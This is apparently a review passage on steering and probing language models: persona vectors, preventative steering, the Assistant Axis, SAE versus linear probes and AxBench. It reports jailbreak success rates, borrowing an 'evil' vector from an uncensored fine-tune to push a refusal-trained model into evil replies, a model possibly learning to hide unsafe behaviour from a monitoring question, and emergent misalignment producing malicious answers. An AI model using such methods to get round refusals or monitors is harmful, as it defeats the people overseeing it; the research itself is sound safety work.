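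Subtracting the score of the model's own reply matters because some prompts call for warmth. If the dataset's reply to a request for a pep talk scores 7 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own reply scores 6, the model has little to learn from the dataset's reply. A reply that scores only 4 is a more dangerous training example if the model's own would have scored −1, because the difference is 5 rather than 1.

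The projection difference predicted well which of the constructed datasets would induce which trait. Chen and colleagues then tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Models trained on the samples with the highest projection difference showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and models trained on the samples with the lowest usually showed less. The pattern held even after a language model had removed every sample that openly displayed the trait.

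Some of the flagged samples would have been hard to spot by reading. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and training on answers to vague questions made models hallucinate more. The researchers had named the traits in advance but not these causes, so a supervised direction can sometimes help find an unlabelled cause of a named trait.

### Steering during training

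Subtracting a persona vector after fine-tuning reduced the unwanted trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards worked better. They call this preventative steering and compare it to a vaccine.

A one-dimensional example shows the logic. Let $a$ be the level of sycophancy the weights produce, starting at 0, and suppose the model fits the training data best when its total sycophancy is 5. Normal training raises $a$ to 5. If the researcher adds a steering vector of strength $c$ during training, the best fit is at $a + c = 5$, so training raises $a$ only to $5 - c$. With $c = 3$, $a$ reaches 2, and with $c = 5$, it stays at 0. Removing the vector after training leaves the model's sycophancy at $5 - c$.

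By the same arithmetic, if harmless data match the model's existing level, say 1, then steering at $c = 3$ should push the weights to −2, below where they started. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, observed something like this when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct medical answers and on answers the model had generated itself. Scores for sycophancy and hallucination dropped from their normal levels to about zero, while MMLU scores barely changed. The score for evil was already near zero and stayed there.

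Their main experiment asked whether preventative steering also blocks things that the model is supposed to learn. When a model learns true facts that are new to it, it may also learn to state things it is unsure of, since to the model both are statements that it would not otherwise have made. Chen and Arditi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Accuracy on the facts rose from about 6% to 93%, and hallucination increased too. They then raised the strength of each kind of steering until hallucination was back at its original level:

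| Method | Strength needed | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 93% |
| Subtracting the vector afterwards | 2.0 | 37% |
| Adding the vector during training | 1.25 | 79% |

Preventative steering is clearly the better method, and Chen and Arditi describe its side effects as minor, but a loss of 14 percentage points matters if the training was meant to teach the facts.

### Changes in refusals

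MMLU doesn't measure which requests a model refuses, so Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested refusals directly in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using the same two models and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination raised trait expression from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. The team repeated the fine-tuning with steering strengths from 0 to 3 and measured how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of attacks.

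| Model | Trait | Trait expression at strength 3 | Attacks that succeed, strength 0 | Attacks that succeed, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
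| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, preventative steering only partly suppressed either trait. These results look worse than those of Chen and Arditi, who brought hallucination back to its original level, but Chen and Arditi steered at every layer. Tang and colleagues steered at just one, and their training data pushed the trait close to its maximum.

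The hallucination vector changed refusals much more than hallucination. Most of the drop in successful attacks came at strengths up to 1.25, where the models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of runs, so someone checking only general ability would have missed the change in refusals.

One possible reason is that the hallucination vector also includes a general willingness to answer, since researchers extract it by contrasting replies that answer an unanswerable question with replies that decline to. If so, adding the vector during training would lead to weight changes that offset this willingness, and the model would refuse more once the vector was removed. Tang and colleagues also think that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, but they offer another explanation for much of the effect. The hallucination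 data seem to have eroded refusals, and preventative steering may have counteracted this. They measured attack success only on the fine-tuned models, so their results can't show whether steering restored the original refusals or added new ones.

The effect was toward greater safety for hallucination, but mixed for sycophancy. On Llama, successful attacks rose slightly. On the larger Qwen model, results on the HarmBench benchmark did not change, and those on StrongREJECT improved from 67% to 61%. However, compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run without a confidence interval, so the smaller differences may be noise.

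Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models as they generated replies. This reduced both traits to below 6% and left the text coherent, except when the hallucination vector was subtracted from Llama at the highest strength, where coherence fell to 40%. These results can't be fairly compared with those for preventative steering, because the original models had not gone through the harmful fine-tuning.

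### Origins in pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for persona vectors in 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text of all kinds, before it is trained as an assistant. A model at this stage doesn't follow system prompts, so they had it continue text about a character called Alex. For sycophancy, one description said Alex was compelled to please people and abandoned his opinions at the first sign of disagreement, and the opposite description said he was intellectually honest. The rest of the procedure was much the same, except that they added a second score to exclude incoherent text.

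Usable vectors for some traits appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens. They may exist earlier, because the extraction method fails until the model can write coherent text that shows the trait. The evil vector appeared early and soon reached its full effect. The humour vector hardly worked even at the end of pretraining, although humour was easier to steer in a second model, Apertus-8B.

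Most of the vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues added were about half as long as a typical activation, which is a large change. They therefore tested two controls, random vectors of the same length and vectors computed from the same replies with shuffled labels. Neither control affected the traits much, and the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times larger. This is good evidence that the effects depend on the vectors' direction and not just their length.

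Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished assistant. After pretraining, the assistant went through three stages of training: imitation of example replies, preference training on better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The vectors' effects on evil and sycophancy dropped mainly at the preference stage but didn't vanish. In Apertus, though, most of the early vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

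Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that training a model as an assistant adjusts existing persona directions rather than building new ones. The evidence more clearly supports a weaker version of this claim. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones from pretraining, which is far above the near-zero value for random directions but leaves a lot of room for change.

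The extracted vector also depended on how the researchers elicited the trait. They extracted evil vectors separately from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from short stories. The cosines between these vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector raised evil scores in all three kinds of text, by 4 to 26 points on the 100-point scale. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the only direction for the trait, which was also true of the vectors that Braun and colleagues extracted using different prompts.

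They also checked how much the results depend on the judge. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with a DeepSeek model gave nearly the same vectors, with cosines of at least 0.93. Human raters agreed with the judge 91% of the time, but they rated only pairs in which the judge had scored one reply below 20 and the other above 70. The judge's scores are harder to trust in less clear cases. In one example from early in pretraining, Alex's manager asks whether a new process is an improvement when it plainly isn't. The steered text says that Alex "would be told that it was" and then talks about an answer programmed into his brain. The judge scored this text 79.2 for sycophancy. In the unsteered text, Alex guesses that the new process is a good thing and says he is happy with how things are, which seems at least as sycophantic.

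### Traits that resist extraction

The requirement that a model show a trait when prompted becomes a serious obstacle once safety training has taught it not to. Zeng and colleagues applied the procedure to 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and sorted each trait by two numbers. One was its score without steering, $B$. The other was $\Delta$, the average increase when they added the vector at their highest strength, 2.5. They call a trait

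- natural if $B \ge 70$ and $\Delta \le 10$,
- steerable if $B < 70$ and $\Delta \ge 10$, with the trait generally increasing as the steering gets stronger,
- intractable if $B < 70$ and $\Delta \le 10$, or if the model won't produce usable examples.

| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
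| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Primary-school teacher (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out evil, for which the usual procedure produced no vector at all.

Traits that a developer would want were mostly natural. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results rated 7 of the 17 clinician traits as desirable, including all six natural ones, such as empathy, and rated the other ten, such as premature reassurance, as undesirable. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or unwanted styles, including hyperbole in both models, hallucination in Qwen and sycophancy in gpt-oss.

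Part of that contrast comes from the scale, since a trait that already scores 85 out of 100 can gain at most 15 points, while one that scores 5 can gain 95. Subtracting the vectors to see whether the natural traits weaken would have been a fairer test of whether those traits resist steering, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this systematically. The vectors also add little to the sorting. A shortcut that used only the unsteered score and whether the model would produce examples at all gave the same label as the full method for 49 of the 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss.

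The study's authors acknowledge other weaknesses. It includes no random vectors for comparison, and the judge was gpt-oss-20b, so it graded its own replies. On three traits, its scores followed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1-mini's when both judged replies from a third model.

Zeng and colleagues also added two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated the other in 67, and both collapsed in 40. In all 40 pairs that collapsed, both traits were steerable. Each vector was added at full strength, so the combined vector could be up to twice as large as a single one, and some pairs might combine better at lower strengths.

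gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil replies whenever the word "evil" was in its system prompt, so Zeng and colleagues had no evil examples from which to compute a difference of means. They instead used a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to comply with almost anything. On that version, prompts for and against evil produced average evil scores of 56 and 4. They extracted a vector from it and added it to the original model, whose average evil score reached 62.

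When safety training makes a direction hard to extract from a model, a direction taken from a closely related model can therefore still be effective. This is useful for auditors, but it also means that refusing to produce examples doesn't protect a model whose weights are public. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44, and some replies were still refusals. In those replies, the model's written reasoning often started toward harmful content and then returned to its safety policy. The results don't show that the original model has a single direction for evil, or that it would use this one without steering.

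### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues took a broader approach than extracting one trait at a time, which doesn't show how traits fit together. They extracted vectors for 275 characters, including an editor, a ghost and a swarm, from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each character, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, and a judge sorted the 1,200 answers by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. A role vector is the average activation over a character's responses in one of the first two groups.

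They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The first direction had much the same meaning in all three models. Characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators, analysts and consultants were at the other. The ordinary assistant persona was close to the evaluators' end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1. On each of the next nine directions, it was well inside the range.

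Nobody had labelled the roles by how much they resembled an assistant, so this part of the method is closer to discovery than to supervision. It can still only find variation among the characters that the researchers and their language model thought to include. For later experiments, Lu and colleagues returned to a difference of means, which they call the Assistant Axis:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

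The vector's cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. The paper recommends this version because another model's first component might represent something else.

Steering away from the assistant made models more likely to adopt a role's identity as their own. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own, but when steered it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Stronger steering often made responses mystical or theatrical. Steering toward the assistant made models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same harmful questions asked directly.

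The axis also affects models that have only been pretrained. Lu and colleagues added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models then described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. The assistant persona seems to draw on helpful human characters learned in pretraining, which fits the early origin of the trait vectors.

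Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the assistant persona without a jailbreak by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, especially when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to describe its own experience.

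Where a reply fell on the axis depended heavily on the user's latest message, so what Lu and colleagues call "persona drift" need not be gradual. A numerical summary of that message's meaning explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing an information broker involved in insider trading, then returned to the assistant range after a series of ordinary requests for explanations. The conversation as a whole still matters because it affects what the user says next.

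Moving away from the assistant was only moderately associated with harm. In a separate test, the first turn gave the model one of the 275 roles and the second asked a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its usual character but does little to identify the character that replaced it.

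Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character. With $v$ scaled to length 1, activation capping changes an activation only if its score on the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $\tau = 5$ and the score is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and raises the score to 5. If the score is 8, the minimum is 0 and the formula leaves the activation unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would shift that activation too.

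Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so capping could work somewhat less well on new jailbreaks. They also replayed several conversations that had gone badly. In one, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its reply acknowledged the distress and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people. Most of these experiments used simulated users, and none of the models used step-by-step reasoning, so it is not yet known how well capping works for real users of current systems.

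## Supervised directions and sparse autoencoders on the same benchmarks

In 2025, several groups tested whether SAEs help build detectors when labels are already available, and most found that ordinary probes did at least as well. The idea was that if an SAE has split the activations into meaningful features, a detector that combines a few of them should need fewer examples than one that weighs thousands of coordinates, and be less likely to learn quirks of the training data. The results on steering are more disputed.

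### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some are simple, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, and others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, they recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token and trained two kinds of detector. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and small neural networks, which read the activation directly. An SAE probe instead reads feature strengths, and they built it in three steps:

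1. Run every training activation through the SAE's encoder to get a list of feature strengths.
2. Keep the $k$ features with the largest gap $\lvert \bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-} \rvert$, where $\bar z_i^{+}$ and $\bar z_i^{-}$ are the average strengths of feature $i$ on positive and negative examples.
3. Train a logistic regression on those $k$ strengths, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

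Most tests used $k = 16$ or $k = 128$, with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. The SAE dictionary is learned without labels, but labels are used both to choose the features and to weight them.

With so many SAEs and values of $k$ available, a researcher could easily find a combination that beats the baseline on the test data by luck. Suppose a baseline and an SAE probe are equally good, and each independently has an equal chance of scoring 0.88 or 0.92 on the test data. The baseline averages 0.90. The better of the two scores is 0.92 three times out of four, so it averages 0.91, and the SAE probe appears to add 0.01. With ten such methods, the best score would average almost 0.92.

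To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, and only then looked at its test score. They did this once with a pool of baselines and once with SAE probes added to the pool. The difference in test scores estimates how much a researcher would gain from having an SAE, because each choice uses only information the researcher would have at the time. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach.

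With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. An SAE has little to offer when labels are plentiful, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Pool with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
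| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Pool with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Covariate shift | Different wording or language at test time (8 datasets) | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Worse overall |

They didn't use the pool for the last two conditions because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. The pool is also biased against SAEs, because each extra SAE probe is another chance to choose a method that did well on the validation data by luck. But SAE probes also lost on average when the researchers compared them directly with logistic regression, so this bias can't account for the result. Tests on Llama-3.1-8B, which left out covariate shift, gave similar results. Probing performance trended slightly upward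 across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

One of the failures under covariate shift occurred because the SAE had learned a narrower concept than the one the researchers had in mind. A single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC above 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

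They also had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions seemed, and dropped the less relevant ones. This raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but didn't help on a third. On the living-room task, the feature that o1 ranked last, described as firing on laboratory equipment, transferred slightly better than any of the other seven. Either its description was wrong or the test data had a quirk.

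SAE features did have an advantage on real label errors. In CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, "An example of these substances be tobacco" is labelled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues checked 1,000 of the labels, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of them. On the disputed sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote more often than an SAE probe with 128 features, which agreed more often than logistic regression. However, all three were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the single feature must have been less accurate than logistic regression where the labels were right. The labels probably influenced the single feature less, whether they were right or wrong, because they were used mainly to select it.

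### Harmful intent behind new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested distribution shift on a task more relevant to safety, detecting whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with harmful requests from HarmBench and ordinary, harmless instructions from Alpaca. They disguised some of the harmful requests with four jailbreaks and added harmless prompts that look harmful, such as asking how many words a harmful request contains. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful request in capitals.

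They expected SAE probes to do better on the new prompts. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, a probe limited to a few features should pick out those concepts and ignore accidental differences between the datasets. But logistic regression on the residual stream had an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on the new ones. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did noticeably worse than logistic regression on the new ones.

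Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded useful information. Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of the activation $h$. This lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on test prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations reduced the second drop to 0.039. Testing only on familiar prompts can therefore miss this problem.

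This test couldn't have shown a large advantage for SAEs, since logistic regression had left almost no room for improvement. SAEs had also helped improve the data used to train the logistic regression probe. At first, only the harmless prompts included questions, so an SAE feature that fired on question marks was one of the best at separating the two training sets. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, logistic regression would presumably have learned them.

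After this project, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They describe their results as disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change, which also rested on other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring data and debugging strange behaviour. The SAE probes may have failed because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE missed it, and the team left this question open. Their decision didn't depend on the answer, because a linear probe works better in either case.

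Ordinary probes don't always transfer so well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, a model's ability to recognise which questions it can answer. In Gemma 2, residual-stream probes beat SAE features within each domain. Across domains, SAE features transferred inconsistently, and the probes' scores also varied widely, as truth probes' scores did on new kinds of lies.

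### Reading every token and asking the model

The case for SAE probes is stronger when they use every token in the text. Suppose an SAE feature for threats has strengths 0, 6, 0 and 0 on the four tokens of a message containing one threat. A probe on the last token gets 0 from this feature, but a probe that takes each feature's maximum over all tokens, a method called max-pooling, gets 6. Max-pooling suits SAE features much better than raw activations, because each SAE feature is supposed to represent one thing, while individual coordinates of raw activations need not mean anything.

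On 60 of the datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling raised the share on which SAE probes beat the baseline from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline was still reading only the last token. They then gave the baseline access to every token with a probe that learns where to look:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}}$$

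Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The direction $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ is used to read the property. When the comparison allowed a choice between this probe and the last-token probe, and between both kinds of SAE probe, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Much of their apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), by two OpenAI researchers, is the large comparison most favourable to SAEs. It used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 features. The tasks were detecting harassment, detecting violence, distinguishing the model's correct factual answers from its wrong ones, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Max-pooled SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on most of these tasks. They did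 worse on the reviews when labels were scarce, apparently because most of the information about sentiment is at the last token and pooling adds noise. Max-pooling the raw activations made ordinary probes worse. The paper did not test a probe that learns which tokens to read, so it doesn't show whether SAE probes would beat one.

They mainly wanted to know whether either kind of probe improves on asking the model. They gave GPT-4o a passage followed by a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and subtracted the score of "No" from the score of "Yes", which needs no labelled examples. They also combined asking with probing, in a method they call prompted probing. They put the same question after the passage and trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the prompt.

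Asking the model directly was a strong baseline, but every kind of probe could beat it with enough labels. Prompted probing needed the fewest labels, and with plenty of them it was about as good as the max-pooled SAE probe. It also transferred best. In four tests of transfer to another language or conversation format, it matched or beat an ordinary probe every time, while the SAE probe did worse than the ordinary probe in two. Giving the prompted probe the model's own answer as an extra input did not substantially improve it. The question therefore seems to help by making the model gather the relevant information at the end of the prompt, where the probe can read it more precisely than from the model's "Yes" or "No".

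The gap between probing the model and asking it was largest on factual answers. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set chosen to be difficult for GPT-4o, so judging its own answers was especially hard for a model. Tillman and Mossing also kept only questions for which five sampled answers were all correct or all wrong. Correctness therefore depended only on the question, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the kinds of question the model can answer, without detecting errors in particular answers.

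Prompted probing takes more computation than ordinary probing because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached. Putting the question at the end reduces the extra computation when a developer monitors for many things at once, since all the questions can share the processing of the passage. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a model could learn to recognise the monitoring question and hide unsafe behaviour from it, a risk that probing the original activations avoids because no question is added. Asking the model directly would probably have worked better if they had put more work into the questions or let the model reason before answering. They also report that, in an informal comparison, a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

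### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods on both detection and steering. It used two layers from each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts (for example, the Golden Gate Bridge) sampled from a public list of SAE feature descriptions. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses without it. The detection test also included harder negatives that used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, such a negative might use "bank" in a text about money.

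Wu and colleagues tested two versions of the SAE method. In one, they used the feature whose description had supplied the concept. In the other, they used the feature that best detected the concept in the 144 labelled responses.

For steering, each method had to get the model to work the concept into its responses to unrelated instructions. A language model scored every response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

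$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. Two responses that Jørgensen and Hansen collected while testing SAE features on AxBench show how this works. With steering toward alcohol, Gemma translated "good evening" into French correctly and then urged the reader to drink responsibly. It scored 2, 2 and 1, which gives 1.5. With steering toward China, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending sights in Beijing. It scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so the overall score was 0.

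The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
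| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, while LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it.

Most of the SAE's deficit on detection came from choosing the wrong feature, since using labels to choose the feature closed about 90% of the gap to difference of means. But a classifier that only counts words did almost as well as the SAE with label-chosen features, so the detection test is weak evidence of which method best represents abstract concepts. Many of the concepts have distinctive vocabulary, and the positive and negative training examples came from different language models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a word-counting classifier can benefit from statistical quirks of generated text.

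The methods differed far more in steering. Difference of means beat the SAE in 58.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half, but both scored far below prompting. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the SAE, as expected if detection and steering need different directions. Using labels to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but slightly harmed steering. ReFT-r1, whose training included steering, steered much better than any other method that adds a single direction. Prompting still had a large lead over ReFT-r1 on the 9-billion-parameter model, where prompting averaged about 1.07, compared with about 0.71 on the smaller model.

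Taking the concepts from SAE descriptions can put the SAE at a disadvantage, even though each concept has a feature that is supposed to match it. If a feature's description is wrong, the SAE steers toward something else and fails, whereas the supervised methods learn from examples written to fit the description. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAE's poor scores partly reflect the quality of the descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss more abstract patterns.

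### Features matched to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen's May 2026 reply begins with this weakness. They discarded the existing descriptions and labelled features in Gemma-2-9B's SAEs by matching them to post tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, as described earlier, on subjects from cooking to law. They removed tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept the 50 best tag-feature pairs. They tested these features on AxBench, with the tags as concepts.

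On several forums, the features scored about as high as AxBench's figure for LoRA, though still below prompting. A control with 100 random features and their original descriptions gave results close to AxBench's, so the improvement didn't come from a difference in software or judging. It shows that some SAE features steer much better than the AxBench average suggests, but it isn't a like-for-like comparison with the other methods:

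| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 sampled feature descriptions | Tags from the 50 best feature–tag pairs |
| Choice of feature | By description, or by detection on 144 examples | By match to tagged posts and expected steering effect |
| Steering strengths tried | 14 | 20 |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |
| Edit to the activation | Add the feature's direction | Set the feature's strength to a fixed value |

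The most serious difference is in how the concepts are chosen. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether each method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure starts with many tags and many features and keeps only the pairs that fit best. It wouldn't help a developer who wants to steer toward a tag with no good match, and such failures don't lower the average.

The tags also seem to be easier concepts. Prompting scored higher on them than on the original descriptions. LoRA might have too, but Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from AxBench without running it on the tags. They reply that easier concepts can't explain the whole improvement, because the tags mostly closed the gap between SAE features and prompting on the concept score alone, while a large gap remained with the original descriptions. This is a fair point, but selecting the best-matching pairs would also help to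 close that gap.

The two studies differ less in how they tuned strength than Jørgensen and Hansen's description suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength separately for each feature and describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the best strength for every concept and method. In both studies, the researchers chose the strength on some instructions and scored it on others. Jørgensen and Hansen used 15 instructions in each round instead of 5, so they were less likely to choose a poor strength by chance.

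The two kinds of edit are also closer than they look. To set feature $f$ to strength $\alpha$, Jørgensen and Hansen change its entry in the SAE's list of strengths, decode the list, and add back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the changed feature cancels out, leaving

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's original strength and $d_f$ its direction. On any token where the feature wasn't active, $z_f$ is 0 and this is ordinary steering. Most features are inactive on most tokens, so the type of edit probably explains little of the improvement.

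### Choosing features by their effect on the output

The filter for features that seemed unlikely to steer came from Dana Arad and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features. Their output score measures a feature's effect on what the model writes. This helps because choosing features only by the text they fire on has a weakness: a feature could respond reliably to posts about baseball without making the model write about baseball.

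In Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, however, the output score improved steering only modestly. Most of the gain remained when they chose features only by how well they matched the tags. Those features also steered better than random ones when the researchers returned to the original descriptions. Features that track a topic closely may therefore also tend to be good at producing it. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, and it contrasts with AxBench, where choosing features by detection didn't help steering. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches, while AxBench required a feature for every concept, whether or not a good one existed.

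The result may not extend to other models. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs. They also had doubts about AxBench's judge. In one case, steering toward Spain made Gemma write a comment in Spanish in its code, and the judge gave the output 0 for the concept.

A fairer comparison would compute a difference of means from the same tagged posts and test it on the same tags with the same choice of strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run this test, so their results don't show whether someone who already has the tagged posts gains anything from an SAE. For probes, the detection studies mostly found no such gain. But all these benchmarks supply the concept in advance, so they can't measure how well an SAE finds concepts that nobody has named.

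## Finding causes of behaviour that nobody labelled in advance

People explaining a model's behaviour often don't know in advance which concept matters. A full explanation would name the representations active during the behaviour, show that they cause it, and show that nothing important is missing. The third step is needed because adding a representation can produce a behaviour that removing it doesn't stop. For example, a model might misbehave whenever either of two features is strong. Adding the first would then make the model misbehave, but removing it wouldn't stop the misbehaviour while the second was still strong.

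### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. It is a hard case for supervised methods because "insecure code", the obvious label for the training data, doesn't describe the model's new behaviour.

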